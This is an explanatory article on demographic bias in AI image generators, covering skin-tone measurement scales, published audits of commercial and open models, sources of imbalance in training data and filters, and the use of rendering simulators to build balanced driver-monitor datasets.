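# Demographic Bias in AI Image Generators and the Use of Human Simulators to Diversify Training Data

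## Image generators, simulators and the measurement of skin tone

Demographic bias in AI image generators is the tendency of programs that turn text into pictures to show some groups of people too rarely or draw them less accurately than others. It matters partly because people generate so many images. By November 2026 they were making 4 billion a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Generated pictures are also used to train or test other systems, such as pedestrian detectors, which researchers call downstream models. The pictures' flaws can carry over to these systems. Pictures can also come from a parametric simulator, a graphics program that renders a scene from explicit settings, each of which the user can change while the others stay fixed. A simulator lets its user balance a dataset by design, but its pictures differ from real photographs.

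A team building a driver monitor, a camera and program that warn a driver who looks away or falls asleep, needs pictures of dark-skinned drivers at night. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, gives the team a commercial reason to want them. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) awards points for driver monitoring only if the system works for Fitzpatrick skin types 1 to 6 (a chart described below), for drivers from their late teens to 80, and in light from 100,000 lux by day down to 1 lux at night.

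The team could photograph people, which would capture real skin under real light but yield few faces. *MS-rPPG* (2026) describes a collection of 50 people aged 20 to 34, covering five Fitzpatrick types. It was made for remote heart-rate sensing, which estimates the pulse from tiny colour changes in video of the skin. *DAOS* (2026), a collection of driver behaviour filmed in a mock-up cabin, has 44 participants, of whom 10 are women. Even an equal split of 50 people over five skin types leaves ten per type. If a monitor failed for one in ten drivers of some skin type, a sample of ten such drivers would contain no failures about 35 percent of the time.

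The team could instead type a request into a foundation image generator, a general-purpose model trained on very large collections of captioned pictures. This costs almost nothing, but the skin and light in the resulting picture never existed, so nobody measured them.

The remaining choice is to render the drivers. Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues (2026), in *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing*, point out that labelling real images pixel by pixel takes costly expert labour, while a simulation supplies exact labels at negligible extra cost. The drawback is the domain gap, the difference between synthetic and real images that makes a model trained on synthetic images do worse on real ones. Surface texture is one cause, since networks tend to rely on local texture, which depends heavily on how a program renders it. Viewpoint, sensor and context can also differ. Night driving adds to the problem because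 cameras inside cars often record near-infrared light, which is invisible to the eye and gives steady contrast by day and night. Stillger and colleagues note that almost all simulators work only in visible colour.

### How a generator learns and what a simulator already knows

Training starts with pairs of pictures and captions, mostly from the web. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) document one such collection in unusual detail in *MONET*. They began with 2.9 billion pairs, removed small, unattractive, unsafe, duplicate and watermarked images, and kept 103.8 million. Web captions are often short and wrong, so they had several vision-language models write new ones. About 13.8 million of the images they kept came from other image generators, so flaws can already pass from one model to the next.

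Most current generators use diffusion or a close relative of it. During training, the program takes a picture and mixes in random noise. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) gives the standard recipe, which in words is:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The picture is almost clean when a is close to 1 and almost pure noise when a is close to 0. A neural network receives the noisy picture and a numerical encoding of the caption, and estimates the noise. The program compares this estimate with the noise it actually added and adjusts the network to reduce the error. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network can start from pure noise and a new caption, called the prompt, and remove noise step by step until a picture appears.

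Classifier-free guidance makes it possible to adjust how strongly a prompt affects the image. According to *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026), the network makes one noise estimate with the prompt and another with an empty prompt, and the program combines the two to strengthen the prompt's effect. Some newer systems work differently. OpenAI (2025) described its earlier DALL·E as a diffusion model but the image generator in GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning that it builds its output piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it. Such a model still learns from pictures and text, so the same questions about bias apply.

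An image generator has no variable for skin pigment. Users can control skin tone only through the wording of the prompt, and the captions used in training seldom mention skin. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, searched the captions of a standard collection of 123,287 images and found 12 that described someone's skin tone. If a prompt doesn't specify skin tone, the generator bases it on the images that accompanied similar captions. If a prompt does specify it, other attributes that the user didn't ask to change, such as clothing or setting, may change with it, which is called entanglement.

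In a simulator, the user first chooses the skin colour, face and lighting, and the program then computes what a camera would record. In *True to Tone*, Schneider, Menezes and colleagues (2026) took skin colours from 827 photographs by four methods, applied each colour to a virtual face in two ways, and lit every result with three lighting set-ups. This produced 19,848 images, each in under four seconds. Some pairs show the same face with the same skin colour and differ only in lighting, which no prompt to an image generator can guarantee. The rendered skin colour can still be wrong even though the settings are known, and Schneider and colleagues found larger colour errors for darker skin.

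### Three meanings of bias

The word "bias" covers at least three faults in a generator, and a cure for one may leave the others untouched.

Under-representation means that a group appears less often than in a stated reference population. A fidelity gap means that the generator draws a group less accurately than others, even when the prompt asks for that group. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites generated figures with white torsos and black limbs. Adding "dark-skinned" to every prompt might give our team the right number of dark-skinned drivers, but all of them might still have badly drawn eyes, and the eyes matter most for detecting drowsiness.

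Amplification means that the output is more skewed than the training data. It is easy to confuse with under-representation, which can occur without it. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang measured skin tone in FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs, and classed 33.7 percent of the faces as dark. They then generated 10,000 faces with each of two models trained on it. Dark skin made up 33.5 percent of the first model's output and 34.7 percent of the second's. Both models nearly reproduced the imbalance in the training data, with the first amplifying it very slightly and the second slightly reducing it.

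With text prompts, amplification is much harder to establish. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, an open generator whose training pictures are public. For each of 62 occupations they computed

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. For engineers T was 25 and G was 10, so amplification came to 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations was 12.57 points.

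Most of that amplification was an artefact of the comparison. Caption writers mention gender mainly when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68 percent of the female mechanics had a caption that gave their gender, against 30 percent of the male ones. A search for captions containing "mechanic" therefore brings in many pictures captioned "female mechanic", while the test prompts don't mention gender. When Seshadri and colleagues dropped captions that stated gender, average amplification fell to 8.66 points. When they also kept only captions worded like the prompts, it fell to 4.35. Among engineers whose captions did not state gender, women made up about 10 percent, the same share as in the generated pictures.

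Smith and colleagues still use the drop from 25 to 10 percent as their example of amplification, and they describe such exaggeration as something the core network does to meet its training objective. The experiment by Seshadri and colleagues suggests otherwise, at least for gender and occupation in this one early model. Choosing captions that resembled the prompts removed about two thirds of the measured amplification, and when they used the training captions themselves as prompts, minimal amplification remained.

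### Compared with whom?

A group can be under-represented only relative to a reference population. Suppose a generator, asked for 100 lorry drivers, produces 20 with skin in the two darkest of six classes. If the standard is equal shares for all six classes, there should be about 33, so the group is under-represented. If the standard is the country's population, and 12 percent of people have such skin, the group is over-represented. If the standard is the country's lorry drivers, and 30 percent of them have such skin, the group is under-represented again.

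Smith and colleagues found both kinds of standard in use, with equal shares called demographic parity and real-world shares called proportional representation. Neither is a neutral default, because equal shares can depict a workforce that does not exist and real-world occupational shares carry the results of past exclusion into new pictures. Generators also tend to miss real-world shares. The survey cites an audit in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of United States workforce figures.

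Population shares are arguably the wrong target for a safety test. The more dark-skinned drivers a test includes, the more precisely it can estimate a monitor's error for them, whatever their share of the population. Euro NCAP's rule is consistent with this reasoning, since it calls for the whole range of skin types and sets no proportions.

Subgroup error is a downstream model's error measured separately for each demographic group. Concern about it goes back largely to *Gender Shades*, the 2018 audit in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru sorted faces by Fitzpatrick type and showed that commercial gender classifiers could be biased against women with darker skin. Similar concerns soon arose in driver drowsiness detection. *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms* (2019) tested standard drowsiness datasets in a South African setting, and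 *Bias Remediation in Driver Drowsiness Detection systems using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) tried to repair failures on groups that were under-represented in the training data. Later results have not all followed the pattern found in *Gender Shades*. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), eight pedestrian detectors did about equally well overall on light and dark skin, but significantly worse on children.

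### Charts for skin

*Gender Shades* also made the Fitzpatrick scale common in computer vision, though the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in the 1970s to predict how skin would react to ultraviolet light, not to record its colour. The scale originally had four types, starting with skin that always burns, and Fitzpatrick later added types V and VI for brown and dark skin. Schumann and colleagues cite a study in which only 42 percent of an ethnically diverse group fitted the standard definitions. The scale also divides light skin more finely than dark, so a system could pass a test on type VI and still fail on some of the skin tones in that type.

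The Monk scale, published by the sociologist Ellis Monk in 2022, has ten shades and describes appearance only. People still have to match a face to a shade by eye. Schumann and colleagues gave photographs of 19 people to annotators in five countries, and the median rating was within one shade of Monk's own rating for all but one person. Individual ratings varied with the rater's location in a separate test with professional photographers, where those in India tended to rate one person at shades 3 to 5 and those in the United States tended to rate the same person at 5 to 7. Monk's own rating was 6. For difficult images, Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three in total.

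Neither chart measures race or ethnicity, which are social categories. Skin tone varies widely within each category and overlaps between them. Thong and colleagues report that up to half of dermatologists nonetheless use Fitzpatrick types to describe race or ethnicity. The distinction matters to the team with the driver monitor because a prompt for "a Black driver" names a social category without specifying a skin tone, while a simulator's pigment setting specifies only the tone. A dataset with equal numbers from each ethnic group may still contain very few people with dark skin.

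### A number that depends on the lamp

The individual typology angle, or ITA, removes the human judge. It uses CIELAB, a colour system built to follow human perception, in which L* is lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white) and b* runs from blue to yellow. The formula is

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

and lower values mean darker skin. Schneider and colleagues list the usual six classes:

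| Class | ITA |
|---|---|
| I (lightest) | above 55° |
| II | 41° to 55° |
| III | 28° to 41° |
| IV | 10° to 28° |
| V | −30° to 10° |
| VI (darkest) | below −30° |

The measure's inventors developed it to study tanning in white skin. It leaves out a*, the green-to-red axis, which they acknowledged would be needed to describe other populations properly. Lighting is a bigger problem when the measure is applied to pictures.

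Skin with L* = 65 and b* = 15 has an ITA of arctan((65 − 50) / 15) = 45°, which is class II. Moving a small lamp from 1 metre away to 1.4 metres halves the light. CIELAB values depend on the cube root of the light, and the cube root of one half is about 0.794. The lightness formula has an offset of 16, so L* becomes 0.794 × (65 + 16) − 16, or about 48.3, while b* becomes 0.794 × 15, or about 11.9. The new ITA is arctan(−1.7 / 11.9), or about −8°, which puts the same skin in class V, three classes darker. Halving the light again lowers the ITA to about −58°, in the darkest class. A camera's automatic exposure would undo some of this change, but the amount cannot be determined from the finished picture.

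Thong and colleagues distinguish the apparent skin colour in an image from the true colour of the skin. The closest graphics term to true colour is albedo, the colour of a surface independent of the light falling on it. Recovering albedo from a photograph is partly guesswork, because dark skin in bright light and light skin in dim light can produce the same pixels. Schneider and colleagues measured skin colour in their 827 photographs, all standardised portraits taken under controlled light, using four methods, two of which tried to remove the effect of the lighting. The methods still gave no majority class for 18.6 percent of the faces. Schumann and colleagues matched pixels directly to the nearest Monk shade and got inaccurate labels even from patches of skin they had cropped by hand.

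Skin tone and lighting therefore need to be controlled and recorded separately. A simulator allows this because skin albedo and lighting are separate settings. Photographers can approximate it by rating each person's skin tone in good light and applying that label to their night-time pictures. This is the only way to label near-infrared footage, because a single-channel image lacks the yellowness value needed to compute an ITA. A text prompt doesn't control or record the two separately. If a team asks a generator for dark-skinned drivers at night and checks the results by ITA, a picture can pass either because the skin is dark or because the cabin is dark. A driver monitor trained on pictures that passed because of the dark cabin would have learned from light-skinned drivers in poor light.

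## Audits of released image generators

Auditors run the same prompts through an image generator many times, label the people in the pictures and compare the totals with a reference. If the prompts mention no gender, age or skin tone, the totals show the generator's defaults. Auditors don't need access to the model's code or training data, so they can test commercial systems as well as open ones.

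Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, used about the barest prompts possible. The study asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", adding only the word "photorealistic". Each prompt ran 400 times on each system, which gave 3,200 images. DeepFace, an open-source program that estimates gender, race and age from a face, classed 95.9 percent of Gemini's people and 96.9 percent of GPT's as white. Their average estimated ages were 26.5 and 31.7 years. The two systems differed sharply on gender:

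| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

Pooling the two systems gives 61.5 percent women, which is not representative of either. An auditor who had tried only "someone" would have concluded that both systems favour women.

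### Removing the light from a face that never existed

Skin tone was harder to measure because of the lighting, so Balestri tried to remove its effect in two steps. The first evened out local contrast in the lightness channel and blended the result equally with the original. The second took the brightest pixels outside the face as a sample of white under the scene's light and adjusted the colours of the whole picture accordingly. A mask then kept the skin and left out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth. The program sorted the remaining pixels into four colour clusters, averaged the largest and found the nearest colour on the Monk and Fitzpatrick scales.

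For each prompt, 89 to 94 percent of GPT's faces were Fitzpatrick skin type I or II, and none were V or VI. Gemini's were somewhat darker, with about 2 percent in types V and VI.

It is hard to know how well the correction worked, because a generated face has no true skin colour to compare the result with, and Balestri checked the corrected pictures by eye. A cream wall looks much like a white wall lit by warm light, so the correction could wrongly cool the skin. The brightest background pixels are also a poor guide to how much light falls on the face. Women's skin measured darker than men's, and Balestri suspects this is partly because the generators often paint blush on women.

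Mismatches between race labels and measured skin tone in the published tables are another reason for caution. DeepFace labelled 38 of GPT's 1,600 faces as Black, but only about four of the 1,600 measured darker than Fitzpatrick type III, so at least 34 of the 38 measured as type III or lighter. Gemini's results show the opposite mismatch, as about 33 faces measured as type V or VI but DeepFace labelled none of Gemini's faces as Black. Some disagreement between race labels and skin tone is normal, but a mismatch as large as GPT's suggests an error in the classifier, the lighting correction or the matching to the chart.

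### Emotions and emergencies

Prompts for training data usually describe a person doing or feeling something. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly available models, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. Their basic prompt was "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing", and six variants described the person as happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful. They kept 1,000 faces per model and prompt, 56,000 in total, and labelled them with FairFace, a classifier of gender, race and age.

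When the prompt specified no emotion, all eight models over-represented people under 40 relative to the world's population. In six models, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80 percent of the faces. Most models also over-represented faces that FairFace estimated as White. In three models, these faces made up more than 80 percent of the total, compared with about 11 percent of the world's population.

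One of those three, Kolors, is Chinese. The Western and Chinese groups had similar averages, but models within each group differed widely. Hunyuan, also Chinese, stood out with about 90 percent Asian faces. Writing the prompt in Chinese raised the share of White faces in three of the four models and did not bring the models closer to China's population. In Kolors, a gender-neutral Chinese prompt cut the share of women from 46.2 percent to 0.3 percent.

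Wei and colleagues found that adding an emotion to the prompt changed the demographics of the people shown. They measured the change by total variation distance, which is the smallest fraction of pictures in one set that would have to change groups for it to match another set. The distance from the basic prompt, averaged over the models and over gender, race and age, was 0.17 for "happy" and 0.48 for "angry". "Angry" raised the share of people aged 40 to 59 from 7.5 to 53.8 percent. "Disgusted" raised the White share from 49.0 to 81.4 percent and lowered the Asian share from 26.3 to 2.1 percent.

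This entanglement could do real damage in a training set. If a team generated calm drivers with one prompt and angry drivers with another, the angry ones would be much older on average. A monitor trained on these pictures could learn to detect middle age instead of anger.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EmergencyBias*, studied pictures of six emergencies: a drowning, a fall on a subway platform, a fall in a city street, an apartment fire, a car accident and a flood. Seven models each generated ten pictures for each of 60 prompts, for a total of 4,200. The models also generated 1,050 pictures of matching scenes without an emergency. Three multimodal language models labelled the person in danger and the nearest bystander, and the study used the majority label. The figures below exclude prompts that specified what kind of person the bystander was.

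For gender, age and skin tone separately, Tang and colleagues computed

bias score = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − 1/n|

where n is the number of groups and pᵢ is the share of people in group i. Men made up 85.67 percent of the people in danger, so the gender score for that role is (35.67 + 35.67) / 2 = 35.67 points. Averaging over both roles and all three attributes gave each model an overall score. The scores ran from 17.55 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image to 37.12 for Qwen-Image-2512.

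A model that drew the same gender, age group and skin band every time would score about 46, so the scale ends there rather than at 100. The least skewed model reached 38 percent of that maximum, and the most skewed reached 80 percent.

Pictures of emergencies were more skewed than pictures of matching ordinary scenes, with pooled scores of 22.13 and 13.82 respectively. Dark-skinned people made up 4.81 percent of those in danger and 6.33 percent of bystanders. Older people made up 7.86 percent of those in danger, even though two of the six scenes show falls, a leading cause of injury in old age. A team building a fall detector from such pictures would have few examples of older people, who most need it.

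Newer commercial models also have stereotyped defaults. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT Image 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image on neutral prompts and had a vision-language model rate how closely each picture fitted a known stereotype, from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49, Gemini averaged 3.16, and the older Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 3.22. Dai and colleagues chose the benchmark's 1,831 scenes from 4,705 candidates because another model, Qwen-Image, had produced stereotyped pictures for them, so the scores do not measure how often stereotypes appear in ordinary use. They do show that many of Qwen-Image's stereotypes recur in systems from other companies.

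### Balanced totals, missing people

Most of the figures so far describe one attribute at a time, which can hide the absence of a whole group. Suppose a team generates 100 drivers:

| | Light skin | Dark skin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Men | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The set contains no dark-skinned women, although separate audits of gender and skin tone would each show perfect balance. A driver monitor trained on the set would have no examples of dark-skinned women to learn from, and testing on the set could not measure the monitor's error for them.

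Wei and colleagues found a less extreme case in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Of the 1,000 faces it generated for the basic prompt, 97.4 percent were under 40, 17.2 percent were female and 13.9 percent were Black. If these attributes were unrelated, about 23 of the faces (0.974 × 0.172 × 0.139 = 2.3 percent) would have been young Black women, but only six were. FLUX and Qwen-Image also generated fewer than expected, 19 instead of 25 and 17 instead of 21, but chance could explain gaps that small.

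Wan2.1 generated 64 faces of young Black women, more than the 53 that world population shares would imply but fewer than the 93 predicted from its own totals for age, gender and race. The other four models generated none. That problem would have shown up in an ordinary audit of race, since fewer than 1 percent of the faces they generated were Black.

Two genders, four racial categories and three age bands make 24 combinations. On average, 16.5 of these combinations had fewer than 10 faces among a model's 1,000. Seven of the eight rarest were of people aged 60 or over, which matters for the driver monitor because it has to work for older drivers too.

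Image generators can also depict a group but show little variety within it. Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan compared three versions of Stable Diffusion in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (August 2025). With each version, they generated 50 pictures for each of 93 stigmatised identities, seven of them racial or ethnic, and 50 of a person with no identity given. They used a program to locate the skin and measured the variety of skin tones by ΔE, a colour difference scaled to human vision. Viewers can barely tell two skin tones apart when ΔE is 5 or less.

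Within racial and ethnic groups, the average difference from the group's mean colour fell from 7.18 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 5.04 in Stable Diffusion XL. Pictures of Black people became much darker, with lightness falling from 45.88 in version 2.1 to 32.68 in XL. A team that prompted XL for Black drivers would probably get very few with medium-brown skin. XL's pictures of a person with no stated identity varied even less, with an average difference of 4.79, so the model seems to have become more uniform in general.

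### Why audits point in different directions

In the plain portraits, 93.7 percent of the people drawn by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image were women, while the people in the emergency pictures were mostly men. The two audits used different prompts and different Gemini models, with Tang and colleagues testing Gemini 3.1. Both audits tested GPT Image 1.5, which allows a more direct comparison. Its gender split was 20.6 points from even in the plain portraits and 28.3 points in the emergency pictures, averaged over the two roles.

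Audits can also disagree because they use different labels. Balestri reports that almost all the generated people were white, while Tang and colleagues most often found medium skin, which they define as shades 4 to 6 on a ten-shade scale. Gemini's faces in Balestri's audit averaged between 4.2 and 5.1 on the Monk scale, depending on the prompt, so similar faces could count as white in one audit and medium-skinned in the other.

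Audits also disagree about Stable Diffusion XL. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, made 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion and labelled them with DeepFace. The share of faces labelled white rose from 56.7 percent in version 1.5 to 60.7 percent in XL, whereas Wilson and colleagues found darker skin in XL. Both findings can be right, because Gupta and Brown counted race labels in pictures of workers, while Wilson and colleagues measured the lightness of skin pixels in portraits.

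Whether women are underrepresented or overrepresented in generated images can also depend on the baseline. In the United States workforce statistics that Gupta and Brown used, 9 percent of pilots are women. The three earlier versions of Stable Diffusion generated 12 to 20 percent women for pilots, which is too few compared with equal shares but too many compared with the workforce. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated 2 percent, which is too few by either baseline.

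Wei and colleagues found that the excess of White faces in Western models shrank when they used the populations of the United States and Europe as baselines instead of the world's population. The excess of young adults remained under every baseline, which makes it the audit's most robust finding.

Newer versions of Stable Diffusion are not reliably fairer. Across all occupations, men made up 77.0 percent of the people in images from version 1.5, 77.3 percent in 2.1, 81.0 percent in XL and 70.1 percent in 3 Medium. Gupta and Brown also report that results became more sensitive to wording, with the standard deviation of the male share across five phrasings rising from 9.6 to 13.3 points. That evidence is weaker because each phrasing had only 20 pictures per occupation, and with so few, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of about 11 points for an occupation with an even gender split.

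A faster version of an image generator may produce a different mix of perceived skin tones than the original. *DefaultShift* (2026) compared accelerated generators with reference models on 32 occupation prompts, using 64 random starting points for each. One accelerated version, Turbo, shifted the mix by an adjusted total variation distance of 0.111. The distance for another, Lightning, was 0.016, too small to distinguish from zero.

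### What the labels and pictures leave out

Classifier errors distort an audit most when a group is rare. Suppose a generator draws 10 dark-skinned women among 1,000 people. A classifier that recognises nine of them, but also puts 1 percent of the other 990 people in that group, will count about 19. That is nearly twice the true number, and more than half of the people counted would be misclassified.

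The choice of labeller also changes the measured rate of stereotyping. When Dai and colleagues had two AI models classify the same Qwen-Image pictures, one marked 52.5 percent as stereotypical and the other 37.0 percent. The models assigned opposite attributes to only 0.8 percent of the pictures. Most of the difference came from one model answering "neither" more often, so the direction of the skew seems more reliable than its size.

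Checking a classifier on generated faces is difficult because the faces have no known correct labels. Wei and colleagues used the prompts as labels, so if they had asked for a young Asian woman, they expected FairFace to classify the face as one. But a mismatch may be the generator's error rather than the classifier's. Dai and colleagues found that Qwen-Image, which Wei and colleagues also audited, followed only 54 percent of requests that went against its strongest stereotypes.

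FairFace classified gender correctly in 97 percent of photographs, race in 90 percent and age in 73 percent. It separated Indian and Latino faces so poorly that Wei and colleagues merged them with Middle Eastern faces into one category, "Others". Their audit therefore cannot show whether a generator leaves out Indian people while drawing many Latinos. Human raters also confused these groups. Tang and colleagues compared their automatic labels with those of four people on 400 pictures, but report agreement only for behaviour, such as whether the bystander helped, not for gender, age or skin tone.

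Classifiers trained on photographs may also become less reliable as generators change. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) scored the attractiveness of 51,300 faces from 27 generators. Between Midjourney versions 6 and 8, the attractiveness gap between generated faces and photographs of real people shrank from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations in the automated scores, but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale in human ratings. Gender and race are easier to judge than beauty, but DeepFace and FairFace also learned mainly from photographs, so auditors cannot assume that their error rates hold for each new generator.

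Alvero and colleagues partly controlled for classifier bias by running the same classifier on real photographs, and other audits could do the same. On one measure, White faces scored 0.61 standard deviations higher than Black faces in generated pictures, but only 0.23 higher in photographs. A constant bias in the classifier could not make the gap larger in generated pictures than in photographs.

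Auditors can make generated images easier for a classifier to label by asking for simple pictures. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) describes prompts that request one person facing the camera, with a neutral expression and a clean background, like an identity photograph. The audit's results may not hold for more complex images, such as a driver half turned away in a dark cabin.

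Audits of commercial systems also go out of date quickly. Balestri tested the versions available on 28 January 2026, and by November OpenAI had introduced Images 2.6. A provider can change a system without telling its users, so a team that relies on an audit needs to repeat at least part of it on the system it uses. Audit scores can also leave out refusals. Gemini 3.1 returned no picture for 21.2 percent of the neutral prompts in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, mostly ones about race, religion or profession, and its average score covers only the prompts that produced pictures.

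Finally, an audit of outputs cannot establish why they are skewed, so it cannot test Balestri's suggestion that Google may have over-corrected an earlier male skew while OpenAI's model stayed closer to its web data. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Baumann, 2026) reports that commercial systems, including GPT Image 1.5, silently rewrite prompts before generating images. The 99.2 percent share of men for "a human being" could therefore come from the image model or from words added during rewriting.

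## Where the imbalance enters a generator

To find out which part of a system skewed its pictures, researchers compare the output with the training pictures, run one model at several settings, or give a model both the original and rewritten versions of a request.

The easiest generator to explain is an old one. StyleGAN2 turns a list of random numbers into a face and takes no prompt, so it has no text to encode, strengthen or rewrite. It learned from FFHQ, the collection of 70,000 face photographs mentioned earlier. Chang, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity Generative Sampling for Learning with Synthetic Data*, ran the same classifiers on FFHQ and on 50,000 random StyleGAN2 faces:

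| | FFHQ photographs | Random StyleGAN2 faces |
|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 73.1% | 69.8% |
| Mixed | 17.1% | 20.8% |
| Dark skin | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| Young | 64.9% | 63.0% |
| Old | 35.1% | 37.0% |

Both sets have roughly seven light-skinned faces for each dark-skinned one, and nearly two young faces for each old one. Chang and colleagues counted only Fitzpatrick types V and VI as dark, which helps explain why their share of dark-skinned faces is far below the one-third that Thong and colleagues reported for the same photographs. Classifier errors should affect both columns similarly, so the match is convincing evidence that StyleGAN2 copied the mix in its training set. In a text-to-image system, the mix can change at more points.

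### Pictures and captions

Many open generators were trained on LAION, a family of datasets that list web pictures with their captions. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled every person a detector could find in one of these datasets. Excluding figures too small to judge left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million pictures. Their classifier labelled about 42 percent of these people as men and 35 percent as women. It labelled about 28 percent as White, four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. More than half had no clear racial label, so White people made up more than half of the rest.

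Race labels of this kind are partly subjective. On 648 test pictures, the classifier's agreement with two human annotators was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.65.

*Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) found a similar imbalance in a sample of 79,902 faces from a larger LAION collection. White people made up 50 to 60 percent of the faces, and people aged 20 to 39 were heavily over-represented. The male share was 57 to 61 percent when measured with FairFace and above 70 percent with DeepFace, so the male majority is more certain than its size. The multilingual half of the collection was somewhat more racially diverse than the English half, but even more male.

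Some attributes in the collection are also associated with each other. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues measured these associations with a score from −1 to 1. A positive score means that a combination appears more often than chance would predict, and its value is that excess as a fraction of the largest excess possible. Men and anger scored 0.42. If 59 percent of all faces are male, this means that about 76 percent of angry faces are male (59 + 0.42 × 41). People under 30 were under-represented among angry and disgusted faces, though the link between age and emotion was weak overall.

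The same link was strong in the generated portraits that Wei and colleagues audited, where adding "angry" to the prompt made the people much older. The eight models may have been trained on other data, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that something after data collection can turn a slight tendency into a strong one.

### What filters discard

Developers don't train on everything they collect. LAION dropped image-caption pairs that didn't seem to match, then removed duplicates and low-quality entries. MONET contains fewer than 4 percent of the pairs collected for it.

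A filter changes the mix of people whenever it keeps pictures of one group more often than pictures of another. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of the pictures, and a filter keeps 60 percent of that group's pictures but 80 percent of everyone else's. The group's share falls to 6 / (6 + 72) = 7.7 percent. A second filter with the same gap lowers it to 5.9 percent. A filter can have this effect without any rule about people if it scores blur, beauty or decency a little differently for different groups.

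There is some evidence that safety filters flag pictures of women at a higher rate than pictures of men. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) describes a test in which the checker that screens Stable Diffusion's finished pictures flagged 36 of 4,614 as unsafe. Women accounted for 35.04 percent of the source images but 51.61 percent of the flagged ones. The second figure corresponds to 16 of 31 pictures, presumably those with a gender label, and chance alone would produce a share at least that high about 4 percent of the time. The sample is small, and the checker screens output, not training data. But a developer who cleaned a training set with a similar program could lose pictures of women at a higher rate.

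Selecting training pictures for beauty seems to have mattered less, at least for gender. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained for longer than version 1.4 on a subset of higher-quality pictures. Seshadri and colleagues found nearly the same gender amplification in both on their basic measure, 12.57 points in version 1.4 and 12.07 in 1.5. Both versions had some of this training, so the comparison could easily miss an effect.

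Dead links remove pictures too. LAION distributes web addresses, and when Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tried about a million of them, only 46 percent still led to a downloadable picture. Two teams that train on LAION a few years apart therefore unintentionally train on pictures of different people.

### Does a generator exaggerate its data?

Girrbach and colleagues used labels for a whole collection of training pictures to test how closely output follows data. They took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the share of women in training pictures captioned with it, then generated 100 pictures of such a person with each of two early versions of Stable Diffusion. The share of women in the training pictures and the share in the generated pictures had a correlation of 0.80. The test was inconclusive for race because too few of the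 words appeared often enough with people who were not White.

A strong correlation does not show whether the generator exaggerates the imbalance. Seshadri and colleagues traced most of the apparent exaggeration in Stable Diffusion to differences between the training captions and the prompts. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, average amplification was only 0.68 points.

That figure somewhat understates the model's amplification, because more than half of the captions stated the person's gender. The model followed those captions 98.41 percent of the time, which left almost no room for amplification. For captions that didn't state a gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Both figures are small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

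Results for short prompts depended on the wording. After Seshadri and colleagues matched the captions as well as they could, 1.11 points of amplification remained for prompts that began "A photo of the face of" and named an occupation, and 8.72 points remained when the opening was "A portrait photo of". Some of the remaining amplification may come from differences in what a word refers to in the captions and in the generated images. For example, training captions with the word "president" often describe heads of companies and clubs, while the generator draws heads of state.

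On this evidence, the early Stable Diffusion models mostly matched their training captions, but the prompt "engineer" still produced only 10 percent women.

### From words to a face

Before a generator can use a prompt, a text encoder converts the words into numbers. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP's training data are not public, and Seshadri and colleagues could not separate CLIP's contribution to the imbalance from that of the rest of the system.

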